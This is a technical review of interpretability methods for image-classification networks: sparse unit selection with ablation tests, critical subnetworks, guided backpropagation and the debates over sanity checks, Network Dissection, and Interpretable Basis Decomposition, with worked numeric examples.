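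Averages are also less informative for fully connected neurons, which made up most of the units selected for the full ImageNet set. Such a neuron usually receives information from the whole photograph, so there is no small patch to crop. That may be why many ImageNet averages show general layouts, such as the outline of a castle, church or coast, or a hen or robin from a particular viewpoint.

Someone still has to decide what each average image shows, so the method reduces manual inspection but does not remove the observer's bias. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas accordingly list it among the methods that cannot guarantee a meaningful concept for each feature.

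### Removing the selected units

Oramas and colleagues tested whether the selected units matter to the network by ablation, that is, by setting their outputs to zero. They used four sets of images:

| Images | Classes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | Eight layers, five of them convolutional |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | VGG-F |
| ImageNet cats | 13 kinds of cat | VGG-F, trained further on the cats |
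| Fashion144k | 12 cities | A network based on VGG-F |

For each one, they compared the original network with three versions: one without the units that the μ-lasso selected from all layers, one without the units it selected when restricted to convolutional layers, and one without units picked at random from the same layers. They set the limit μ to 10 throughout.

Removing the selected units lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and the drop was largest when the selected units came from all layers. Oramas and colleagues conclude that fully connected layers contain important information, and that methods restricted to convolutional layers, such as CAM and its variants, miss part of what the network has learned.

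The sizes of the sets only partly support that conclusion. Across the four collections, the method selected 92, 46, 104 and 248 units from all layers, and 101, 28, 111 and 180 from the convolutional layers alone. In the first and third collections, the set from all layers was smaller, so the number of removed units can't explain the larger drop. In the other two, it was considerably bigger, and part of the difference may come from removing more of the network.

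If the unit counts cover all classes together, as the experiment implies, the 1,000 ImageNet classes share at most 248 units. Most of these units must then contribute to more than one class, and the combination of weights must distinguish one class from another.

### Predicting a class without affecting it

The μ-lasso is fitted to human labels, not to the network's outputs, so it can select a unit that has no effect on the class score.

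For example, suppose unit 1 in the two-unit network responds to whiskers and has a weight of 1 for "cat" in the final layer. Add a third unit that gives exactly the same responses but has a final weight of 0 for every class, so deleting it would not change any class score. Units 1 and 3 predict the labels equally well, so the μ-lasso could give all the weight to unit 3. The explanation would then attribute the class scores to a unit that had no effect on them.

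Replacing the labels with the network's outputs would not solve this problem, since the two units would still be interchangeable. But it would help with wrong predictions, which are often the ones that most need explaining. When a network misclassifies an ox as a dalmatian, the method uses the "dalmatian" weights, which it learned mainly from the difference between real dalmatians and other things. Those weights might not reflect a quirk of the network that causes errors only on oxen.

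The sparse linear model may also omit units that the network uses. When two units carry the same information, it may select only one of them, even if the network uses both. Oramas and colleagues mention this kind of redundancy as a possible reason why the two versions of their method selected different numbers of units.

Ablation shows that at least some of the selected units affect the network's predictions, and that they do so more than random units from the same layers. If none of them had any effect, setting them to zero would not have changed the accuracy.

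The test gives much weaker evidence about any single unit, because the researchers removed each set as a whole. A few units could have caused most of the drop while the rest had no effect. The researchers also measured mean accuracy over all classes, so the result doesn't show that the units selected for "leopard" matter for leopards in particular.

Random units may also be too easy a comparison. Under a fixed budget, the μ-lasso tends to select units with large responses, because they need less weight to change the prediction. Silencing these units probably disturbs a network more than silencing weaker ones, regardless of what they detect. Random units with similarly strong responses would have been a fairer control.

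*Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) removes a single filter and records how much accuracy each class loses. For three important filters in the fifth layer of AlexNet, the classes that lost the most accuracy matched the patterns in the patches that activated each filter most strongly.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores each filter by its Shapley value, a game-theoretic average of the effect of removing the filter over different combinations of the other filters. This handles redundancy better than removing filters one at a time, because the effect of a filter with a duplicate can be measured once the duplicate is gone. Removing the 40 filters with the highest values for a class sharply reduced the network's ability to recognize that class but did not affect its overall performance. One of the critical filters for "zebra" detected diagonal stripes. These results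 connect particular filters to particular classes, which the experiment by Oramas and colleagues does not do.

### Gates fitted to the network's own output

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas surveyed 22 post-hoc interpretation methods, which are applied to a network after training. They found that only two, the μ-lasso method and Critical Subnetworks, use what is found inside a network to explain individual predictions. Oramas is an author of both the survey and the μ-lasso method. The survey leaves out two relevant techniques that also explain individual predictions: decomposing class weights into concepts and tracing relevance through chosen units.

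Wang, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks*, define a critical subnetwork as a group of units, spread over several layers, whose removal would severely damage the network's performance. (This is not the team that developed Score-CAM.) Three of the four researchers had described a version for single classes a year earlier: Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, attach a gate to each filter. The gate is a number that multiplies the filter's activation map before the next layer receives it, so a gate of 0 removes the filter. For one class at a time, they adjust the gates to minimize:

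Loss = BCE(p, q) + penalty on the size of the gates

Here p is the probability that the full network assigns to the class, and q is the probability that the network with gates assigns to it. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is smallest when q equals p. The penalty is an L1 norm, like the limit in the μ-lasso, and pushes gates towards zero. For ImageNet, the training set contains all 1,000 photographs of the class and 1,000 from other classes.

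This procedure uses the network's own output as its target instead of the labels, and it measures each filter's effect through the layers that follow. It would close the gate of the idle whisker unit, because that reduces the penalty without changing q. However, it takes more computation than the μ-lasso, because it needs a separate round of training for each class, while the μ-lasso handles all classes in one fit.

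To explain a prediction, Wang, Hu and Su replace the full network with the subnetwork for the class and then apply an ordinary gradient-based heatmap method. They tested this by using the heatmaps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs. With Grad-CAM, using the subnetwork lowered the localization error from 54.1% to 51.5% for AlexNet and from 49.2% to 46.9% for VGG16. The error apparently rose from 42.6% to 45.1% for ResNet50, although their table labels both ResNet50 columns as the subnetwork. As Draelos and Carin argued, better localization is not evidence of faithfulness. The heatmap also still combines all the remaining units.

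Andrade (2025) developed a procedure to find sparse circuits for individual categories in AlexNet. The procedure examines the connections between units as well as the units themselves.

Matching the network's output has its own weakness, as *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated. For any one photograph, many units are "dead", meaning their output is zero. Removing other units changes the input to later layers and can switch dead units on. The reduced network may therefore reach the original output with the help of units that played no part in the original computation.

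To show how many dead units pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that repeatedly removes the least important unit still active and never removes a dead one. They ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until only 10% of the units remained, and about 69% of those had been dead before pruning.

They also tested an earlier gate method that the Critical Subnetworks team (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) had designed for single photographs. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the remaining units had originally been dead. Random starting values moved the selection further from the originally active units. These figures may not apply to gates for a whole class, which must work for about 2,000 photographs at once, but the objective is much the same.

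Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting units by their estimated contribution to the output of the unaltered network, because this estimate is zero for a dead unit. The μ-lasso method has the same advantage when it explains a photograph, since it leaves the network intact and multiplies each unit's weight by its actual response. The product for a dead unit is therefore zero, however large its weight.

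## Drawing one unit's response in the image

A sparse linear model produces a list of units but not their heatmaps. The simplest heatmap for a unit is its activation map, upsampled to the size of the photograph. If the map is a 14 by 14 grid and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell becomes a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a leopard's spot and the fur around it may end up in the same block.

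Oramas and colleagues suspect that these blurry maps also mislead people into thinking the network uses a large region, when the unit may be responding to a small pattern inside it. This could be one reason earlier researchers, who inspected the activations by eye, thought that networks focused on meaningful parts of objects.

Upsampling doesn't work for fully connected neurons because they have no grid to enlarge, and these neurons made up most of the units selected for ImageNet. Oramas and colleagues therefore send a unit's response backward through the network to the pixels.

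### Running the network backward

Zeiler and Fergus introduced this kind of backward pass as the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. For a single unit, it works like this:

1. Run the photograph forward to the unit's layer and store the activations of every layer on the way.
2. Keep the chosen unit's responses and set all other units in its layer to zero. This is the starting signal.
3. At each convolutional layer, spread every value of the signal over the patch it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.
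4. At each max-pooling layer, send the value to the cell that had the highest activation in the forward pass, and give the other cells zero.
5. At each ReLU, let some values through and replace the rest with zero.
6. Continue until the signal reaches the pixels.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that steps 3 and 4 are the same operations backpropagation uses to compute a gradient. DeconvNet differs from the gradient only in its rule for the ReLU. Springenberg and colleagues later combined the two rules into guided backpropagation. Oramas and colleagues use the implementation from *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), which compares all three methods.

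The table applies the rules to four cells of a layer:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU in the forward pass | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Signal arriving in the backward pass | 5 | −4 | 6 | −7 |
| The gradient passes on | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient blocks cells 3 and 4 because the ReLU's output was zero there, so a slight change to its input would have made no difference. DeconvNet ignores the forward values and blocks negative signals, which come from cells that worked against the unit. Guided backpropagation blocks a cell if either its forward value or its backward signal is negative.

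Gradient maps usually look noisy, while guided backpropagation produces clean, sharp outlines. But guided backpropagation removes negative signals, so its result is no longer the gradient of the unit's response.

### Grid patterns and the stride correction

Maps from these backward passes often show a regular grid, especially for units in lower layers. Oramas and colleagues attribute the grid to layers with a stride above 1, where the stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step.

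If a filter is 11 pixels wide and has a stride of 4, the backward pass places an 11-pixel patch every 4 pixels. Along a row, three out of every four pixels lie under three patches, and the fourth lies under only two. Neighbouring pixels also receive different filter weights. One gets the first, fifth and ninth, and the next gets the second, sixth and tenth. This repeats every four pixels and produces a grid unrelated to the photograph.

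Oramas and colleagues remove the grid by running the backward pass at stride 1, after enlarging the signal to fit. If the layer's input is A pixels wide, the filter M pixels, the stride S and the padding O pixels on each side, the forward pass produces a map of width B:

B = (A + 2O − M) / S + 1, rounded down

With a stride of 1, the width would be A + 2O − M + 1. The researchers resample the backward signal to this width by copying the nearest cell.

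For a 224-pixel input, an 11-pixel filter, a stride of 4 and no padding, the forward map is 54 cells wide. At stride 1 it would be 224 − 11 + 1 = 214 cells wide, so the method stretches the signal from 54 to 214 cells, and each original cell becomes a block about four cells wide. The backward convolution then adds 10 pixels, which brings the width back to 224 pixels.

Every pixel away from the border now receives all of the filter's weights, and the grid disappears. However, the backward pass now uses copied values at filter positions where the network never computed a response.

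To check that the smoother maps still mark relevant places, Oramas and colleagues covered parts of the photographs with patches. They sampled the positions from the heatmap, so brighter areas were more likely to be covered, and added patches until they had covered the most relevant 30% of the image. The network's confidence differed by 2% on average from its confidence when they used uncorrected guided backpropagation. They concluded that their maps stay focused on relevant features.

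The result suggests that the correction makes the maps look better without greatly changing which areas they highlight. But Oramas and colleagues don't state which version lowered the confidence more, and the check can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

### Maps that hardly depend on the class

In 2018, two groups reported such a fault. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a trained VGG-16 network a photograph of a tabby cat and ran backward passes from the highest class score, then from the scores of randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps were noisy but changed with the class. The maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation showed the cat clearly but hardly changed with the class.

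The researchers repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using two random classes for each. On average, the two gradient maps differed far more than the two maps from either of the other methods. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. Again, only the gradient map changed much.

Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation mainly reconstructs the input image. They prove that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the method's output is approximately the input image, whichever class it starts from.

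Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters respond to the patch, and the ReLU sets the other two responses to zero. If the backward signal is 1 at both active filters, their weights add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. If the signal is 1 at the first and −1 at the second, the gradient is (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it can add the active filters' weights but not subtract them. With many filters, the parts of the weights that don't match the patch cancel out.

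Small filters make reconstruction easier because each patch needs fewer of them. In one experiment, a network without convolutions produced a worse picture with 70,000 hidden neurons than a convolutional network did with 64 filters. DeconvNet also reconstructs the image when the network has max-pooling, because the stored positions of the highest activations restore the information that DeconvNet's ReLU rule ignores.

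Training changes the reconstruction because trained convolutional filters respond to some patches but not others, so plain areas may disappear while edges remain. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected ones, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as before. Its maps therefore depend on the features learned in the convolutional layers, but very little on the fully connected layers that turn those features into a class.

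### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two general tests for heatmaps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the heatmaps before and after each step. They also tried randomizing each layer on its own. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights change, it can't show what the network learned.

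For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new photographs. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change in the first test, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. In the second test, the guided backpropagation maps for handwritten digits changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird convincingly without a trained network.

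Part of the first result came from a software error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that, because of a bug in the original code, each method's map had stayed the same when the early layers changed. In their own experiment, randomizing the last layer still left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. The conclusion that guided backpropagation ignores all of the weights was therefore wrong, but the evidence that it ignores the later layers has held up.

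Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed when the weights were random and became more disconnected when the labels were random. But on structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM fell in the same group as the two methods that failed.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on classifying crop diseases, gives more recent figures for 40 images of apple plants. It measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, with a correlation of 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Randomizing only the classifier gave a correlation of 0.39 between the old and new Grad-CAM maps. Randomizing the middle and early layers as well lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.18. We should expect some similarity when only the classifier is random, because that changes the weights Grad-CAM gives to the activation maps but not the activation maps themselves.

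### Disputes over the tests

Researchers have since questioned how much these tests prove. The result can depend on how one compares the maps. For example, Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph. When they ignored the signs of the pixels, its maps stayed similar after randomization, but when they kept the signs, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the method of randomizing the weights also matters.

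Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued against using the weight test to rank methods. In a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each heatmap marked most strongly. The network's confidence fell more with guided backpropagation's heatmaps than with the gradient's, although the gradient does much better in the weight test.

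They explain the disagreement in two ways. First, a heatmap of pure noise would score very well in the weight test, because two random patterns rarely resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which raises their scores.

Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and areas with strong activations there will probably still have a large effect on the output. Binder and colleagues give a formula for the chance that weak activations contribute as much as strong ones. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups of activations, equal in number, with one group at least ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much. Even a faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure after the upper layers are randomized.

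Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the weights do, but they recommend using the test only to check whether there is any effect, not to compare methods that pass. Their blurring result also doesn't show that guided backpropagation's heatmaps are class-specific. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs generally contain only one class of object, so a method that outlines the main object could do well on them even if it drew the same outline for every class.

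Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the reconstruction proof to other backward rules, including some used in relevance propagation. They view the maps more favourably and believe they show which information from the image the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. That would make guided backpropagation useful for showing which information passed through the convolutional layers, but not for explaining why the network preferred one class to another.

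Researchers still use the tests, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats weight randomization as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes the layers from the top down, as Adebayo and colleagues did, but omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks.

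### Choosing the class before the backward pass

In response to both 2018 papers, Oramas and colleagues pointed out that their own backward pass starts from a selected unit, not from a class score. The class determines which units to draw, and guided backpropagation only shows which parts of the image each unit responded to. They would be happy to use a better way of drawing units if someone developed one.

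They support this with the class-swap test that produced the "jaguar" explanation for a tabby. They modelled the test on one by Nie and colleagues and ran it with randomly selected classes on their ImageNet and cat networks. The explanations marked different regions, and the difference was clearer in the cat network.

They also noted that their heatmaps highlight uniform areas when colour distinguishes the classes, which an edge detector would not do. But they gave only qualitative evidence that the heatmaps are sensitive to class.

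Their reply is convincing about location, at least for convolutional units. The backward signal starts only in cells where the unit responded and can reach only the pixels in those cells' receptive fields, so units that respond in different places usually produce different maps. The fine detail is less reliable, because guided backpropagation might produce the same sharp picture of an eye for a colour unit and a shape unit.

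Fully connected units are more of a problem. Nie and colleagues compared two neurons in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that their weights had very similar distributions. They inferred from this that guided backpropagation would draw almost the same map for any neuron in the layer. Similar distributions don't prove this, because two neurons can have the same weights assigned to different inputs.

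Sixt and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They started backward passes from the final layer with two random signals and measured how closely the signals agreed as they passed back through the network. For guided backpropagation and most other methods with modified backward rules, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means that the signals are identical except for scale. If single units behave the same way, choosing a different fully connected unit would barely change the heatmap. The class-swap examples suggest that at least some maps differ, but settling the question would require comparing several fully connected units on the same photograph.

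The response also doesn't address the trained weights, because Oramas and colleagues changed the class but did not randomize any layers. We can work out the result for the final layer without an experiment. The μ-lasso learns from human labels and from responses in the layers below the class scores. Randomizing the final layer would change neither, so the method would select the same units for "tabby" and draw the same heatmaps, even though the network could no longer recognize a tabby. The method could detect the change only if it used the final layer's weights to link units to classes.

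## Splitting a class score into labelled concepts

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), a 2018 method by Zhou and colleagues, splits the final layer's weights for each class into parts for named concepts. Randomizing that layer would therefore change the explanation. The concept names come from Broden, a collection of photographs with labelled pixels. Some of the same researchers built Broden a year earlier to match individual network units to concepts.

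### Naming units with Broden

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined five existing image collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Its 1,197 concepts are objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole photograph. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

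Network Dissection names a convolutional unit as follows:

1. Run every Broden photograph through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every photograph.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The counts run over the whole collection.
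5. Give the unit the concept with the highest ratio, as long as it is above 0.04.

The ratio in step 4 is the intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 3,000 pixels as "lamp", and 400 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11, which is well above the cut-off even though the unit misses most of the lamp pixels and more than half of the pixels it marks are something else. The label is therefore the best match in Broden, but it may not accurately describe what the unit detects.

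A unit's label also depends on the threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. At a looser threshold, the best label for both was "brown".

Bau and colleagues asked online workers to check the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

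The researchers also tested whether single units are more interpretable than other directions in activation space. They randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts the layer detected fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, so a network can classify equally well with or without interpretable units. The experiment compared units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still match a concept better than any unit.

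In the extended paper, the researchers used the labels to explain individual predictions. They trained a linear classifier on a ResNet's features to recognize human actions, multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted class, and showed the activation maps of the labelled units with the largest products. The classifier mistook one photograph of gardening for "cutting vegetables". The maps showed that a unit labelled "table" had responded to the ground, which may explain the error.

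These maps are the separate terms of a CAM heatmap, each labelled with a concept. But Network Dissection can't label a unit if its concept, such as the corner of a room, is missing from Broden, and it misses concepts that several units represent together.

### One direction for each concept

IBD represents each concept as a direction in activation space, so a concept no longer has to match a single unit. Zhou and colleagues used the objects and parts in Broden, dropped those with fewer than 10 images, and kept 660 concepts and about 30,000 images.

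They worked with the last convolutional layer. They shrank the pixel labels to the size of its grid and trained a separate logistic classifier for each concept. Each classifier uses a weighted sum of the activations at one cell to estimate the probability that the concept is present there. Training used 20 cells without the concept for every cell with it, and included five rounds of hard negative mining, which concentrates on the negative examples that are hardest to classify correctly.

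The classifier's weights form the concept vector. Their overall size depends on the details of training, so the researchers subtracted a mean and scaled each vector to a length of 1.

On separate Broden images, the classifiers had a mean average precision of 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50, all trained to recognize scenes. A score of 1 would mean that every classifier ranked all cells with its concept above all cells without it. These concepts are therefore easier to detect in the activations of the newer networks, but high precision doesn't show that the network uses a concept.

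A concept vector applies only to the layer in which it was learned. The published code, CSAILVision's *IBD*, includes a script for training new vectors for other networks.

### Writing a class as a sum of concepts

Let w be the list of the final layer's weights for one class, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be concept vectors. IBD writes the weights as

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

The coefficients s₁, s₂ and so on measure how much each concept counts for the class, and the residual r is whatever is left of w.

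The method chooses the concepts greedily. It first tries every concept alone and keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual. It then tries adding each remaining concept, refitting all the coefficients each time, and keeps the best one. The coefficients must be positive, because Zhou and colleagues considered "not a sofa" harder to understand than "sofa". They also wanted only a few concepts per class.

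The first restriction prevents the explanation from showing a concept as evidence against a class. If the weights for the class "beach" point away from the concept "sofa", IBD has to leave that evidence in the residual or approximate it with other concepts.

The same split applies to the class score. Let a be the list of pooled activations for a photograph, and let q·a mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Then:

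Class score = s₁(q₁·a) + s₂(q₂·a) + … + r·a + bias

Each term except the bias is a contribution. The following example has three units and no bias, and each concept vector happens to match a single unit:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "living room" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Concept vector for "wall" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept vector for "sofa" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled activations | 3 | 1 | 2 |

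The best coefficients are 2 for "wall" and 1 for "sofa", which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2). "Wall" contributes 2 × 3 = 6, "sofa" contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and the residual contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The class score is 11, so the shares are 55%, 9% and 36%.

### A heatmap for each term

In a pooled network, IBD makes a heatmap of each contribution the same way CAM makes one of the class score. Both weight the activation maps before averaging them.

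Suppose the three units above have the activation maps (12, 0 / 0, 0), (0, 4 / 0, 0) and (4, 0 / 0, 4), whose means are 3, 1 and 2. The heatmaps are:

| | Heatmap | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Wall" | 24, 0 / 0, 0 | 6 |
| "Sofa" | 0, 4 / 0, 0 | 1 |
| Residual | 8, 0 / 0, 8 | 4 |
| Sum, which is the CAM heatmap | 32, 4 / 0, 8 | 11 |

The CAM heatmap has a value of 32 in the top left corner. IBD splits this into 24 from "wall" and 8 from an unlabelled component. The bottom right corner has no labelled evidence.

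Zhou and colleagues draw each concept's heatmap without its coefficient. Omitting the coefficient doesn't change the pattern, but the maps add up to CAM only if each is multiplied by its coefficient and the residual map is added. As in *Visual-TCAV*, a concept's pattern is the same for every class.

For networks with several fully connected layers, IBD splits the Grad-CAM weights instead. Those weights depend on the photograph, so IBD has to find a separate set of concepts and coefficients for each one. The maps then add up to the Grad-CAM heatmap before the ReLU is applied. The total of that heatmap generally differs from the class score in these networks, so the percentages are shares of the heatmap and only approximately shares of the score.

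### Odd names in the explanations

IBD describes classes as well as photographs. All four networks used "shoe" for the class "shoe shop", but VGG16 also gave weight to "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet's concepts included "glass" and "check-in desk". (For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used pooled versions of AlexNet and VGG16, as in the CAM experiments.)

The explanations can also show why two networks disagree. The correct class for a photograph of a table covered with playing cards was "recreation room". ResNet-18 chose "art school" because of "hand", "paper" and "drawing". VGG16 chose "cafeteria", with "table", "chair" and "map" as its main concepts.

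VGG16 also classified other photographs correctly, but with odd contributions from "airplane" to "crosswalk" and from "sofa" to "market". Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may have been right for the wrong reasons. But the "airplane" classifier might instead have responded to something else in the street, in which case the label is wrong, not the network's reasoning. VGG16's concept classifiers were less accurate than ResNet-18's, which makes this more likely.

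A photograph of a topiary garden gives a fuller breakdown: "hedge" 21.0%, "palm" 7.6%, "tail" 6.6%, "brush" 5.7%, "sculpture" 5.2%, "sheep" 4.5%, "flower" 3.4% and residual 46.0%. "Tail" and "sheep" could refer to bushes clipped into animal shapes. They could also be vectors that happened to fit the remainder of the class weights after "hedge" was accounted for.

### How the dictionary divides the credit

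The contributions and the residual add up exactly, but they would with any set of vectors, including random ones. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that a particular concept's share is correct. That share depends on the other concepts in the dictionary.

For example, suppose a class has the weights (2, 1) and a photograph has the pooled activations (3, 1), which gives a score of 7. Concept A has the vector (1, 0) and concept B has (0.6, 0.8).

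| Dictionary | Coefficients | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 | 6 | | 1 |
| B only | 2 | | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 1.25 and 1.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 0 |

Adding B to the dictionary reduces A's share of the score from 86% to 54%, although neither the network nor the photograph has changed. A and B alone fit the class weights equally well, each leaving a residual of length 1. If IBD stopped after one concept, the choice between them would be arbitrary, and the chosen concept would receive most of the credit.

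This happens because the vectors of A and B are only 53 degrees apart. At 90 degrees, neither would affect the other's coefficient. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) trained their own IBD vectors and measured the angles between all pairs. The average was 85.7 degrees for ResNet-18 and 88.2 degrees for VGG16, but the closest pairs were only 45.5 and 57.7 degrees apart. The vectors of concepts chosen for the same class are probably closer together than the average pair, because they must all resemble the same class weights.

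If one concept vector is a weighted sum of the others, many different sets of coefficients give the same total. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which uses IBD as a comparison method, therefore assumes that the vectors chosen for a class are linearly independent, which rules this out. The coefficients are then unique for a given selection of vectors, but a different selection would still divide the score differently.

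### What the residual leaves unexplained

Zhou and colleagues set out to explain all the information in the layer before the class scores. For ResNet-50 on scenes, the mean residual was 65.9%, and they concluded that the chosen concepts do not capture most of the network's behaviour. The concepts seem to explain the paper's two main examples, the topiary garden and a living room with a residual of 40.2%, considerably better than average.

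The paper doesn't specify what the 65.9% is a percentage of, and the figure depends on what is measured. In the three-unit example, the class weights have a length of 3 and the residual has a length of 2, so the residual is 67% of the length and 44% of the squared length. It contributes 36% of the class score, but that share changes from one photograph to the next. If unit 3 did not respond, the residual would contribute nothing.

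The figure is also hard to judge without a comparison. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units. If coefficients could be positive or negative, 660 random vectors would account for about 660 / 2,048, or 32%, of the squared length of any class's weights, leaving 68% unexplained. IBD's fit is more restricted because it uses only a few concepts and positive coefficients. Fitting random vectors under the same restrictions would show how much of the fit comes from the concepts themselves.

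A low residual would not be conclusive either. In ResNet-18, the layer has only 512 units, so 660 vectors with unrestricted coefficients could normally reproduce any class weights exactly, regardless of how the vectors are labelled.

Zhou and colleagues left Broden's colours, textures and materials out of their dictionary, so it has no entry for "red" or "striped". Some of the residual is probably evidence of this kind. With this dictionary, they might identify the head or the eye in the photograph of the northern flicker, but they could not separate the eye's colour from its shape. A larger dictionary would help with such cases, but the researchers warn that the residual might never reach zero, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

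Named concepts can explain why a network chose one class over another even when the residual is large. Suppose a rival class in the three-unit example has the weights (1, 1, 2). Its score is 8, and its residual also contributes 4. The two residuals cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the difference of 3 comes entirely from "wall". In other cases, the residuals could decide the result while the named concepts cancel. IBD explains one class at a time, so its explanations don't show which case applies.

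Still, reporting the residual is an advantage over the sparse linear model, which has no comparable measure of how much of the class score it misses. The problem is mainly how people read the explanation. Zhou and colleagues usually show the three largest concepts. For the topiary garden, these account for 35% of the score, less than the residual.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) treats everything outside its discovered concepts as one additional component with its own contribution. This makes the decomposition complete by definition, but the additional component still has no label.

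### Finding the directions without labels

A dictionary made for rooms and streets is of little use for medical scans. Doumanoglou and colleagues' 2023 method learns the directions first and labels them afterwards. It relies on the observation that a small patch of a photograph usually shows only one of several mutually exclusive things, such as car or sky.

The method looks for a set of vectors, each with a threshold, that act as concept detectors. Training adjusts them to meet four goals:

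- Only a few detectors respond to each patch.
- At least one of them responds strongly.
- No detector stays inactive across the whole collection.
- Each detector separates the patches it accepts from the rest by a wide margin.

Without the third goal, the vectors scored worse than the network's own units on one of the two interpretability measures, because many detectors could satisfy the first goal by never responding.

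The vectors must also be at right angles to each other, which makes the result a rotation of the original units. In Network Dissection, random rotations destroyed most of the interpretable units, so this method searches for a rotation that increases their number. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that independent concepts such as "car" and "red" need vectors at right angles, since otherwise a car would partly count as red. They concede that this doesn't suit concepts that occur together, such as a car and its wheels.

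If the vectors were at right angles, adding one would no longer change another's coefficient, which would also solve the credit problem in IBD. The credit would depend on the choice of rotation instead.

The researchers named the vectors using Network Dissection with the learned thresholds, and compared the results with IBD on ResNet-18 and VGG16. The new vectors did better on a score that adds up how well all the detectors match their labels, but IBD did better on a score that counts each label only once. Several of the new vectors can have the same name, while IBD learns exactly one vector per concept. One may be too few in some cases, such as when a network represents different kinds of chair in different directions. IBD also had 660 vectors to the new method's 512, which gave it more chances to cover different labels.

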